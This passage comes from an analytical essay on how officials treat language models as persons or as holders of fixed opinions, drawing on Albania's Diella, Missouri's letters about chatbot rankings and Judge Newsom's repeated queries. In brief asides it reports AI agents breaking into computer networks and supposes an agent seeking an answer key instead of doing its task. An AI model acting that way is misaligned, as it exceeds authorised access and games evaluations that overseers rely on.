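Rama's claim is partly true. A program has no bank account or relatives in the construction business, and criminals cannot threaten it. Jakes reported in the *New York Times* in January 2026 that applying for documents through e-Albania had ended an old system in which citizens paid bribes to get them. Rama also told Jakes that fair dealing is difficult in a country where so many people are related, and replacing a clerk with a website can clearly help with that.

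Unlike issuing a certificate, however, awarding a contract requires judging which bid is best. Officials would still decide what the contract requires, which criteria count and what instructions the model receives, and they could ignore its recommendation. A dishonest official could therefore corrupt the process even if the program can't take bribes.

Randomness in the model's output would give corrupt officials another opportunity. Suppose two bids are nearly equal, and a language model recommends company A in 60 per cent of runs and company B in 40 per cent. An official bribed by B could repeat the evaluation until B wins and file only that result. The probability that B wins at least once in five runs is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 per cent. The filed evaluation would look proper, and an auditor could detect the fraud only if the system recorded every run and the official could not delete the records.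 Even if everyone involved were honest, a bidder might win because it described the same offer in phrases that the model happens to score highly.

The Albanian government has not published a way to check any of this. DW found in October 2025 that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. The IT specialist Besmir Semanaj told DW that "Diella is just a chatbot, not an autonomous system". Rama's claim of "100% incorruptible" means a failure rate of zero, and he made it about a system that was not yet doing the job.

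### What Diella has done since

Tirana Times reported that in December 2025 a special court ordered measures against eight people in an investigation of rigged tenders at AKSHI and placed the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse officials of favouring a criminal group in exchange for kickbacks. Authorities ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. As of August 2026 prosecutors had indicted none of the accused, and the contracts under suspicion did not include the development of Diella. In late August police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors regard as a central figure in the scheme, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026).

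The allegations are unproven, but they show where a corrupt person would look for influence. Jakes reported concern that the people who control an AI minister could make it ignore some evidence or give it false data. The program's lack of greed would not prevent this.

Nobody knows whether Diella has reduced corruption. In January 2026 it was helping citizens with online applications, and the government expected that it would soon summarise bids and assess which company was best qualified. Jakes noted that nobody could measure its effect on corruption, since its purpose was to prevent corruption rather than detect it. An analysis from the German Council on Foreign Relations, mentioned in the same article, credited the AI minister with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. This seems doubtful, because Diella had not yet begun to assess bids.

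The actor Anila Bisha has sued the Albanian government over its use of her face and voice for Diella. Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Bisha signed a one-year contract in December 2024 for a website assistant. Bisha says nobody told her the assistant would become a minister. She is seeking €1 million, and the government rejects the claim. She told Shehu that strangers had been calling her "Minister Diella" for months.

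The scandal has not ended the project. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) noted the irony on the first anniversary of Diella's appointment. A week later, Rama praised Diella before the United Nations General Assembly. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he said his government had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable.

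In September 2025 the government planned for Diella to award every tender, but by November 2026 it had retreated from that plan. It launched a new centralised system for public purchasing, in which technology will support every stage while humans continue to make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's official account, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Kokonozi (2026) reports in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella.

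Diella's video message at the launch was still in the first person and described feeling valued when the prime minister asked it to attend, according to JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026). Jakes reports that the 2025 speech to parliament had a similar line about being hurt by criticism, along with a denial that the avatar had any ambitions or personal interests. The government thus presents Diella as a person when it wants sympathy for the avatar and as a machine when it wants trust.

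According to the November message, Diella had handled more than 3 million interactions and helped to issue more than 160,000 documents, and its new version 4.0 let citizens ask for a service in ordinary language. These totals measure use, not accuracy. If one interaction in a thousand sent someone to the wrong service, 3 million interactions would include about 3,000 such mistakes, and the published totals would be the same.

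Diella is weaker evidence of what a politician believes than Murphy's post is. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had used it to distract the opposition, which ended up "debating an avatar" instead of the government's programme. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, described it to Jakes as a way of showing the European Union that Rama took corruption seriously. Rama may understand how a chatbot works, so the case is better evidence of the mental model his government offered its citizens.

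### Why people treat programs as persons

*On Seeing Human* (2007), by Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, sets out the best-known psychological theory of anthropomorphism. It proposes three causes to explain why people attribute human traits to some things and not others, and why some people do it more than others.

One factor is how readily people's knowledge about humans comes to mind. People know much more about being a person than about being a computer, so they start from the human case and correct it if they have better information. They are more likely to start there when a system resembles a human. A chatbot writes "I" and replies in sentences, and Diella also has Bisha's face and voice. An official without technical training has less information to correct the human picture with.

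Epley and colleagues call another cause effectance motivation, the desire to understand and control one's surroundings. When something behaves unpredictably, people can make it seem more predictable by attributing intentions to it. The last cause is the desire for company, which leads lonely people to find human qualities in pets and gadgets. This desire is probably less relevant to the case of a senator writing about chemistry.

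*Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) tested the part of the theory about unpredictability and found that people were more inclined to attribute minds to devices that seemed unpredictable. In a further experiment, anthropomorphising a thing made it seem easier to understand. A language model that samples its answers is unpredictable by design, which may itself encourage people to think of it as a person. Participants in research on chatbots have likewise found varied answers more human. For someone who doesn't know about sampling, "it changed its mind" is a natural explanation of why the program answered differently today.

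The theory fits Murphy's post fairly well. He apparently had not expected the system to be able to do chemistry, it seemed human in conversation, and saying that it "decided" gave him a way to explain the ability. But a theory is easy to fit to a single post after the fact, and Murphy may have been repeating the words of whoever briefed him.

Ordinary Americans increasingly describe AI in human terms too. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues asked a nationally representative US sample for metaphors for AI, because people find it hard to state their underlying attitudes directly. They collected more than 12,000 responses over 12 months and identified 20 dominant metaphors. Scored by language models, the metaphors became 34 per cent more human-like and 41 per cent warmer over that time. The metaphors and these scores also helped to predict how much people trusted AI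 and how willing they were to adopt it. This is a correlation, so trusting AI may lead people to choose friendlier metaphors rather than the reverse.

### Whether human-like wording changes trust and blame

Experiments can separate those two possibilities by assigning the wording at random. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues had 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90 use an imitation chatbot. Some participants only read its answers, while others also heard them. The chatbot called itself "I" for some and "the system" for others. Participants who heard the answers found the chatbot more human and its information more accurate. Using "I" also made the information seem more accurate and less risky, but in only one of the contexts tested.

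In another experiment, reported in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga and colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of invented products, some using human terms and others avoiding them. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human terms, and the type of product seemed to matter more than the wording. Together, the two studies suggest that replacing "I" or "thinks" in an official document would have a small effect at most. Diella's voice and face may have a larger effect.

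Which human trait people attribute to the system also matters. In *The Influence of Mental State Attributions on Trust in Large Language Models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 participants what mental capacities they thought a language model had, then had them make decisions they could revise after seeing the model's advice. Participants who thought the model more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who thought it capable of experiences such as emotions took it, if anything, less often. If this applies to Diella, the talk of data and impartial algorithms could make Albanians considerably more willing to accept its judgment of a tender, but the lines about feeling hurt or valued would have little such effect.

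The evidence on blame is mixed as well. In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put people in a driving simulator with an ordinary car, a self-driving car, or a self-driving car that had a name, a gender and a voice. Participants trusted the named car most, and after an accident caused by another driver, they blamed it less than the unnamed self-driving car. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein, Levine and colleagues described an art-making program to readers as either a tool or an agent. Readers who saw it described as an agent assigned less responsibility to the artist who used it and more to the technologist who built it.

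So human-like language does not always protect the company behind a product. It can make a machine look less culpable, as in the simulator, or shift blame from one human to another. None of these experiments tested officials, and all measured reactions to short encounters. A legislator may react differently after years of human-like descriptions of AI from companies and newspapers.

### Official definitions that compare AI with humans

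The comparison with humans also appears in official definitions of AI. For *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020), Krafft, Young and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and reviewed published policy documents. The researchers preferred definitions based on what a system does technically, while policymakers tended to use definitions that compare a system with human thinking or behaviour.

Krafft and colleagues thought that officials who define AI by its likeness to humans may worry about imagined future machines, which fit that definition better, and neglect programs that already affect people. A definition based on function covers many of these existing programs, such as one that ranks welfare claims for investigation. Language models have weakened this argument since 2020, because a program that can hold a conversation seems humanlike to most people. But the argument still applies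 to the welfare program, which doesn't resemble a person and can seriously harm claimants.

Defining AI by human likeness also fails to indicate how reliable a system is. Suppose a rule covers any program that performs a task requiring human intelligence. It would cover a program that translates legal documents correctly 60 per cent of the time as well as one that does so 99.9 per cent of the time. That may be acceptable if the definition is only meant to decide which systems the rule covers, but the rule would then need a separate standard for how often those systems may fail. An official who thinks of the program as a trained translator may not notice that this standard is missing.

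### When it helps to describe a program's goals

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended describing machines by their goals. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics. The design stance relies on the assumption that a thing will work as its maker intended, as when someone predicts that an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven. The intentional stance is to treat the thing as an agent with beliefs and desires, and to predict that it will do what it believes will satisfy its desires.

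Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. Its opponent could not work out its next move from the electric currents inside it, and would struggle even with a copy of the program. But a player who assumes that the computer wants to win and can see the threats on the board will predict many of its moves. For Dennett, this success justifies talk of beliefs and desires, without anyone having to find a desire to win in the circuits.

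On this view, Vice's objection to Murphy overlooks that it is reasonable to describe a system as an agent that makes decisions if treating it as one predicts what it does. This argument has become stronger as companies have built agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described the apparent motives of AI agents that had broken into another company's systems. Someone securing a computer network needs to know what such agents tend to seek, and a list of token probabilities would not help with that.

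Murphy's sentence does badly by Dennett's standard, though, because "It decided to teach itself" does not help anyone predict what ChatGPT will do next. If anything, it implies that ChatGPT will go on to choose another subject to study, which a model with fixed weights cannot do. Rama's claim does better in one respect, since it leads people to predict, correctly, that Diella will not ask for a bribe. But it fails as a prediction about tenders because it leaves out everyone else who can influence the result.

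A chess computer also pursues the same goal in every game, whereas a language model may pursue a goal in some runs and not in others. Suppose investigators give an agent the same task 200 times, and in 30 runs it searches for the answer key instead of doing the work. "The agent wanted the answers" is a fair description of those 30 runs but leaves out the other 170. Reporting that the agent searched for the answers in 15 per cent of runs allows a regulator to compare this version with the next one. The investigators can also test the supposed motive by changing the task so that the key no longer affects the score. If the agent searches for the key in order to score well, it should then do so less often.

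They would also want to know who gave the agent access to the key and who chose the scoring system, since a company can change both. An official can't learn any of this from a single transcript, and has the same difficulty when deciding whether a chatbot is politically biased.

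## One answer taken as a fixed opinion: Missouri's letters to four AI companies

On 23 June 2025 an American advocacy group asked six chatbots to rank the last five US presidents on antisemitism, and three of them put Donald Trump last. On 9 July the office of Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, demanding documents that would explain the rankings. An attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, can sue companies for misleading consumers. Bailey's evidence of bias was a single published result for each chatbot.

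### The test and the letters

The group, MRC Free Speech America (2025), campaigns against what it regards as censorship of conservatives. It asked each chatbot to rank the presidents "from best to worst, specifically in regards to antisemitism".

| Chatbot | Trump's place in the group's test | Did Missouri write to the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | Last | Yes |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Last | Yes |
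| Meta AI (Meta) | Last | Yes |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Refused to rank | Yes |
| Grok (xAI) | First | No |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | First | No |

Bailey (2025) told Microsoft that three of the six chatbots, "including Microsoft's own Copilot", had rated Trump "dead last" and that one had refused to answer. He was wrong about Copilot. In the group's post, which is the letter's only source for the test, Copilot is the chatbot that refused, and the Washington Examiner also reported the refusal. Bailey's own press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, names only ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini as having ranked Trump last, though it lists Copilot among the platforms that gave "deeply misleading answers". The Verge's *A Republican state attorney general is formally investigating* notes that all four letters counted three offenders and concludes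 that Copilot "appears to have been falsely accused".

Copilot refused on 23 June but might have answered on another attempt and ranked Trump last, although the letter cites no other attempt.

James Lawson, Bailey's acting chief of staff, signed the letter to Microsoft. Citing the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, a state law against deceptive selling, Bailey's office asked whether Microsoft had a policy of designing or coaching its algorithms to disfavour people for their politics, and whether it had reason to believe that the algorithms did so "in practice". The office wanted all documents about suppressing inputs to produce "a deliberately curated response". It also wanted everything on the training data, weighting or design that had led Copilot to rank Trump unfavourably, including "any records reflecting decisions to treat him differently". Microsoft was to get in touch if a reply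 would take more than 30 days.

Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reports that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not respond. Missouri does not appear to have sued anyone over the rankings. Bailey soon left to become co-deputy director of the FBI. Catherine Hanaway was due to succeed him on 8 September 2025, according to the Missouri Governor's Office's *Governor Kehoe Announces Catherine L. Hanaway as Missouri's Next Attorney General*.

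In a later letter, sent in August 2026, the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026), including Missouri, complained to OpenAI that one of its experimental models had gained unauthorised access to several computer networks. One event is enough to justify that kind of letter, because a break-in does damage however rarely the model would repeat it. A single answer is weak evidence for an accusation of bias, though, because the accusation is about what a chatbot tends to say.

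### The picture in the letter

Bailey told Microsoft that "we're supposed to believe" chatbots "simply ferret out facts from the vast worldwide web" and present them without distortion. He attributed this claim to the companies, without quoting any such promise from Microsoft, and said the evidence contradicted it.

His alternative was still a machine that gathers facts and reports them, except that somebody had interfered with which facts it selected. Chance plays no part in either version. If the machine's answer is settled before anyone asks, and the answer is wrong, then someone must have decided to make it wrong and may have left a record of the decision.

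The picture is partly right, because Gemini, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Copilot could all search the web. But the model still writes the ranking one token at a time. Suppose that for first place it gives Joe Biden a probability of 45 per cent, Barack Obama 30 and Trump 15, with George W. Bush and Bill Clinton sharing the rest. The software picks a name at random according to these probabilities, and that name changes the probabilities for everything that follows, including the reasons given for the ranking. Nobody at the company chose the order, so the company will have no memo explaining it.

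Companies make choices that shift these probabilities. They select training text, write hidden instructions and train models on examples of how to handle political questions. Documents about those choices exist, and Bailey had reason to suspect that they might reveal a slant. They could show why one ranking was more likely than another, but not why a user got a particular ranking on one occasion.

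The answers suggest that the request was not the "straightforward historical question" the press release called it. Bailey pointed out that Trump had moved the US embassy to Jerusalem and signed the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states. Gemini's answer cited Trump's remark about "very fine people on both sides" after a far-right rally in Charlottesville in 2017. DeepSeek's answer included the same remark and still ranked Trump first. Meta AI's answer ranked him last, partly for going too far against antisemitism by threatening Harvard University's tax exemption.

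Any ranking depends on how much each of these things should count, and on whether the question is about a president's own words, domestic policy or support for Israel. Brown (2025) argues in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump* that no objective answer exists because people's values differ. So a ranking, unlike a false statement about a named person, can't be checked against records. A model is also more likely to give different rankings from run to run, because several are plausible continuations of the same question.

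### What a single ranking can show

In describing its method, the group gave the date, the question and which chatbots could search the web. It did not say how many times it ran the question and reported one result per chatbot, so it probably asked each chatbot once.

If a chatbot ranks Trump last on 60 per cent of runs and two people each ask it once, there is a 24 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.4) that the first person sees Trump last and the second does not. The reverse is equally likely, so the two people get different results 48 per cent of the time. Each could then post a genuine screenshot and accuse the other of faking theirs.

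If a chatbot is run once and ranks Trump last, the 95 per cent confidence interval for how often it would do so is 2.5 to 100 per cent. If it ranks him last in 60 of 100 runs, the interval is roughly 50 to 70 per cent, and with 600 of 1,000 it is 57 to 63 per cent.

Single answers are also a poor way to compare companies. If the five chatbots that produced a ranking were identical, and each put Trump last on exactly half of its runs, asking each one once would produce a three-to-two split, in either direction, in 20 of the 32 equally likely outcomes. Readers would see a difference between companies where there was none. The group's actual result is better evidence of a difference, because Grok and DeepSeek put Trump first, not just above last. But a single answer can wrongly clear a chatbot as easily as it can wrongly condemn one. Ranking Trump first may be Grok's usual answer, but if Grok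 does so only one time in five, the test hid what most users would have seen.

According to *Missouri's top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*, when the news agency JTA tried the question itself, ChatGPT cited Trump's dinner with the antisemite Nick Fuentes, his use of the slur "shylock" and his accusations of disloyalty against Jews who vote for Democrats. The group had quoted ChatGPT on Trump's response to far-right violence. The emphasis may have changed by chance, or because of new search results, a new version of the model or different wording. Bailey's press release itself misquoted the question, replacing "in regards to" with "regarding", a change that a person would hardly notice but that can alter a model's answer.

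*How NOT to test AI models*, a post on David Strom's blog, calls the group's test inadequate and criticises Bailey for relying on it. However, it wrongly states that all the chatbots ranked Trump last.

### Testing for a political lean

Bailey could still have been right that the chatbots were biased. A model can favour one side on average even though its answers vary, just as a loaded die can still land on any number. Brown finds it laughable that companies would deliberately train their products against Trump, but accepts that models pick up human biases from their training text.

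To detect a lean, a tester has to vary the wording as well as repeat the question. Suppose a chatbot is asked for the ranking in five different wordings, and puts Trump last in 90, 75, 60, 40 and 35 per cent of runs. The average is 60 per cent, but a tester who used only the first wording would report 90 per cent, and one who used only the last would report 35. Running either wording a thousand times would give a more precise figure for that wording, but would not bring it closer to the average.

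The tester also needs something to compare the average with. Ranking each of the five presidents last 20 per cent of the time would not necessarily be neutral, because their records differ. Narrower questions are easier to judge. The group complained, for example, that chatbots had cited Trump's Charlottesville remark without mentioning that he had also condemned neo-Nazis, though Grok did mention this. A tester could collect 1,000 answers that cite the remark, count how many include the condemnation, and do the same for a comparable controversy about a Democrat.

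Researchers had shown before the letters how much a model's answers can depend on wording. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on a left-right scale and a libertarian-authoritarian one. Most earlier studies had forced models to choose one of the test's answers. Models gave substantively different answers when they could reply freely. Their answers also changed when the instruction forcing the choice was varied or the test's statements were paraphrased.

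Those models are now old, but the lesson about method still applies to a test that the same advocacy group ran in July 2025. According to NewsBusters' *Woke AI Fights Back, Attacks Trump*, the group's researchers asked seven chatbots to answer "in one word" whether Trump was a good president, then substituted the names of other leaders. Using several names improved the method by providing a comparison, but insisting on one word may produce a verdict that the chatbot would seldom give to someone who asked normally.

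Röttger and others later built *IssueBench* (2025), a set of 2.49 million prompts that combine about 3,900 templates, such as a request for a blog post, with 212 political issues. The models showed common and persistent biases across these varied prompts. On a subset of issues, they were all closer to the opinions of Democratic voters than to those of Republicans. This supports Bailey's suspicion far better than his own evidence did, although the study tested how models help people write about issues, not how they rank presidents.

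In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to government work. They had several models divide weight among five aspects of policy documents, including national security and civil rights. In nearly two-thirds of cases, Grok put more than 70 per cent of the weight on one aspect. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude were more than twice as likely to identify several goals in a policy. The pattern appeared in 91 policies and again in 883 further documents.

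Carvão and colleagues argue that this consistency shows the difference is systematic, rather than a result of run-to-run variation or sensitivity to the prompt. The argument is sound for run-to-run variation, because random differences would tend to cancel out over hundreds of documents. It is weaker for prompt sensitivity, because every model received the same instructions, and more documents cannot show whether a different checklist would have changed the pattern. The study also measured how models read policies, not whether they have political opinions.

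### Strategy or misunderstanding

Bailey may not have cared how chatbots work. Brown suggests that the letters were meant to burden the companies and perhaps turn up something embarrassing. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School similarly told Platformer that winning in court is often not the main purpose of such letters. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago said that an attorney general cannot use the threat of a consumer protection case to pressure companies into changing how their products rank a president.

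The mistake about Copilot fits this explanation, since an office that really wanted to know why Copilot had ranked Trump last would probably have found out that it hadn't. Platformer also noted that Bailey had not written to xAI, although Grok had recently been calling itself "MechaHitler". That omission is easier to explain if he was concerned about the ranking rather than antisemitism, because Grok had put Trump first. However, the question about what Microsoft's algorithms do "in practice" is one a sincere investigator would ask.

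It is unclear from the letters what Bailey believed. But even if the accusation was a tactic, it works only on people who take a ranking as the company's considered opinion. Anyone who expected the next user to get a different ranking would first want to know how often Trump came last.

### Neutrality in federal contracts

Two weeks after the letters, Trump signed an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), sets out two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires that models not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas" and that developers not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

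The order therefore defines neutrality by both a model's responses and its developer's intentions. It does not specify whether one slanted response is a violation or only a pattern of them, and it sets no rate or test. One of its examples compares responses to matched requests, where a model refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. Another is a single response, in which a model asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

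The order did require later guidance to "account for technical limitations". Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, issued that guidance in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told agencies to give their staff a way to report "outputs that violate" the principles, which implies that a single output can violate them. Agencies may also ask vendors for the results of bias tests, such as tests with prompt pairs, but they don't have to. The guidance sets no number of runs and no threshold for failing.

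Reports of single outputs help people find problems but mislead them when they compare products. Suppose one model gives a slanted answer once in 10,000 uses and staff use it a million times, while another does so once in 1,000 uses and staff use it 50,000 times. If staff report every case, the first model gets 100 complaints and the second gets 50, although the second is ten times as likely to give a slanted answer.

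A tester can get closer to measuring a pattern with prompt pairs, sending two requests that differ only in, say, the politician's party and comparing the answers. Each pair also needs repeating, because answers can differ by chance. If a model refuses a request 20 per cent of the time whichever party it concerns, a single pair will show it refusing one request and accepting the other 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), even though it treats both parties alike.

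Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, points out that neutrality is hard to enforce because language models are stochastic. She objects that the guidance lacks specific criteria, lets vendors evaluate themselves and usually sends users' complaints to the vendor rather than the government. However, her own coalition's case against Grok also relied on examples, including conspiratorial claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Some outputs are bad enough that an agency should worry about them even if rare, but examples alone cannot show whether Grok is less neutral than its competitors.

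A draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, goes somewhat further. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June 2026 version would require contractors to monitor models under the same principles and keep improving how they detect bias. Before the government could end a contract for bias and charge the contractor for removing the model, it would have to give written notice and disclose enough for the contractor to understand the complaint. If the disclosure included the prompt, the contractor could run it several hundred times and report how often the offending answer came back. A federal appeals judge tried something similar in 2024, on a much smaller scale, with a question about the meaning of a phrase.

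## Repeated questions to a chatbot: Judge Kevin Newsom's opinion in United States v. Deleon

In the summer of 2024 Kevin Newsom, a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, asked three chatbots ten times each what "physically restrained" means. He had noticed that a chatbot could answer the same question in two ways, and he wanted to know whether that made it useless as evidence. In an opinion dated 5 September he decided that the variation made chatbots more useful as evidence. People also vary in how they explain a phrase, so he took the variation as a sign that the models reflect ordinary speech.

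The group that ran the test in Missouri's letters had apparently asked each chatbot once. Newsom repeated his question and published every answer, and he was largely right about why they differed. His conclusion is weaker, because ten answers from one model are not like answers from ten people.

### The robbery and the phrase

Deleon asked for cigarettes in a convenience store and pulled a gun when the cashier opened the register, according to the court's main opinion, *United States of America versus Joseph Deleon* (Rosenbaum, 2024). He left within about a minute with the cash and $40 worth of stamps, and nothing in the record suggests that he touched the cashier. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence for a robbery "if any person was physically restrained". In earlier cases the Eleventh Circuit had counted victims as restrained whenever they had no alternative but to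 comply. All three judges thought those decisions were wrong but had to follow them, so they upheld Deleon's sentence, and the chatbots had no effect on the outcome.

American judges often give a legal text its "ordinary meaning", which is what an ordinary speaker would understand by it. Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase "physically restrained". Rosenbaum looked up each word and combined the definitions, but Newsom pointed out that this method fails for a phrase like "white noise". He thought a language model might help because it learns from text in which people use whole phrases. He had suggested this earlier that year in *Snell*, an insurance case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping".

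### From one answer to thirty

Newsom first asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of the phrase. The answer described limiting someone's movement by physical force or with a device such as handcuffs, which was what he had assumed. He did not want to accept it just because it suited him, so he asked Claude and got much the same definition. He then asked Claude again out of caution.

The second answer was shorter. It still mentioned handcuffs but not straps or restraining jackets, and it left out a note about where people use the phrase. The substance was the same, but Newsom wrote that the difference "rocked me back on my heels a little bit". A printed dictionary gives the same definition every time. He wondered whether the model had accurately predicted how people use the phrase at all.

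Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini the same question ten times each, opening a new chat every time. He reasoned that wildly different answers would suggest a lack of confidence, while answers with a common core would be more likely to have the meaning right. All 20 answers from ChatGPT and Claude mentioned physical force, physical means or physical barriers. Gemini's answers did not always use those terms, but they too were about touching someone or using an object. The answers differed mainly in length and in their examples. One of Newsom's law clerks also asked an OpenAI model with the temperature set to zero and got a similar definition.

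To explain the differences, Newsom wrote that companies design chatbots to vary their answers because people who are brainstorming or drafting want variety. Temperature is one of the settings that control this variation, and he inferred that the free chatbots had it set above zero. He also wrote that a low setting should make answers very similar or perhaps identical, which is consistent with the fact that rounding effects can change an answer even at zero. He was less accurate in calling a response the model's "best" prediction, because an answer drawn at random may not be the most likely one.

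In a footnote, Newsom made two points that casual users often miss. He had asked Claude his second question in the same chat as the first, and the earlier exchange might have influenced the answer, so he used new chats for the experiment. He also rejected the idea that the model was learning from his questions, because its knowledge stays essentially fixed after training.

Newsom suggested that the ideal way to find an ordinary meaning would be to ask every living speaker of American English. Their answers would differ in detail but share a common core, which would be the ordinary meaning. The chatbots' answers followed the same pattern, and Newsom concluded that their variation might make the models better predictors of ordinary meaning. He presented this view as tentative, called his experiment "not perfectly scientific", and wanted models to supplement dictionaries rather than replace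 them.

### What ten identical questions can measure

Asking a chatbot the same question in new chats measures only how much its answers vary from run to run, and ten runs give only a rough estimate. If a chatbot gives a second reading of a phrase in 10 per cent of its answers, there is a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten queries will all miss it. When all ten answers agree, the 95 per cent confidence interval for how often the chatbot would give the agreed reading runs from 69 to 100 per cent. Thirty matching answers from one chatbot would narrow the interval to between 88 and 100 per cent, but Newsom divided his thirty queries among three chatbots.

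Newsom also asked for a definition, not whether Deleon had physically restrained the cashier. He acknowledged that other researchers had asked models to apply a phrase to the facts, but said he wanted definitions because that is what he looks for in a dictionary. But a definition can leave the hard part of a case undecided. A prosecutor could still argue that a gun is a device for limiting someone's movement, or that Deleon confined the cashier to the space behind the counter.

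The clerk's answer at temperature zero contrasted physical measures with "verbal commands or psychological tactics", which would have helped Deleon. None of the first nine ChatGPT answers in Newsom's appendix makes that contrast. A lawyer could build an argument on an extra clause like this, even though it looks like the minor variation Newsom set aside.

A deeper problem with the survey analogy is that the company running a chatbot can change how much its answers vary. Suppose a model must answer yes or no, and at a temperature of 1 it answers "no" 10 per cent of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would reduce that share to about 1 per cent, and raising it to 2 would increase it to 25 per cent, without any change in the public's views on the question.

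A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities for the next word in an answer unchanged. A defender of the analogy could insist on that setting, but would still have to test whether those probabilities match the shares of people who hold each view.

### One model and many speakers

In a Volokh Conspiracy blog post, *LLM AIs as Tools for Empirical Textualism?*, Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert respond directly to Newsom. They put his question from *Snell* about landscaping and trampolines to ChatGPT 100 times. It answered yes 68 times and no 18 times, and in the other 14 it said the trampoline could be landscaping under certain conditions. Newsom's own query had produced a yes. A judge who asked once would have had nearly a one-in-five chance of getting a no, which differs from Newsom's result in substance, not just style.

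Lee and Egbert argue that such answers are "the opinion of the one", not "data from the many", because they come from one model with one set of training data. They are right that 100 runs do not amount to 100 speakers, but they go too far in claiming that a changing answer must be a matter of subjective opinion. A poll also gets different answers from different people, and the share of runs in which ChatGPT answers yes is a fact that others can check. However, this share describes only ChatGPT, and someone has to show that it also holds for the public.

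The post criticizes the judge's mental model of a chatbot but passes on a flawed one itself. It repeats a suggestion that a polite request may lead a chatbot to retrieve information from more courteous parts of the internet, as if the chatbot were a database. A model answering without a search tool does not retrieve anything, and politeness affects it in the same way as any other change of wording.

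A model's training is a further reason to doubt that its probabilities follow public opinion. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether an insurance policy covered the loss in each of 138 imaginary disputes. It compared "base" models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had further training in following instructions. One of Meta's Llama models judged 80 of the 138 losses covered before this training and none after it. Google's Gemma went from 39 to 131. Public opinion was the same for both versions, so at least one version of each model must have been a poor guide to it.

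Purushothama and colleagues also doubt that a model answers a question about meaning by reviewing how people have used a phrase. It more likely imitates what people have written about meaning in sources such as dictionaries, textbooks and language forums. If so, Newsom's thirty answers may draw heavily on the kind of source he was trying to supplement. Their agreement with the definition Rosenbaum had built from dictionaries reassured him, but it would then be weak confirmation.

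Models' answers can also be too alike. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people and models on 25 questions about what is reasonable, a judgment that courts often have to make. The models' answers tended to align with people's, but they varied less and leaned towards governments and corporations. On a question about detaining immigrants, a model's rating was higher than a person's in about 94 per cent of pairings. *Judge AI* (2026) found a similar pattern in the reasons given for a legal decision. GPT mentioned precedent in 99 per cent of its explanations, compared with 61 per cent for human judges. GPT never mentioned policy, so someone who surveyed only GPT would have missed a consideration that 16 per cent of the judges and 63 per cent of law students raised.

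Researchers who want something closer to a survey can give a model a different persona in each run. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) used 127 simulated participants, each with a detailed persona. The runs then differ by more than random sampling, but researchers still have to compare the results with real people's answers.

### Legal questions on which the answer flips

The thirty answers Newsom received varied only mildly, partly because his question was easy. Most people would agree that handcuffing someone is physical restraint. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, used hard questions. They took 500 federal appeals cases in which one judge had dissented, and had a model condense each into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. The model also changed the names, since the original decisions were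 almost certainly in other models' training data. The question was always which party should win.

Three models each answered every question 20 times at temperature zero. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all favour the same party.

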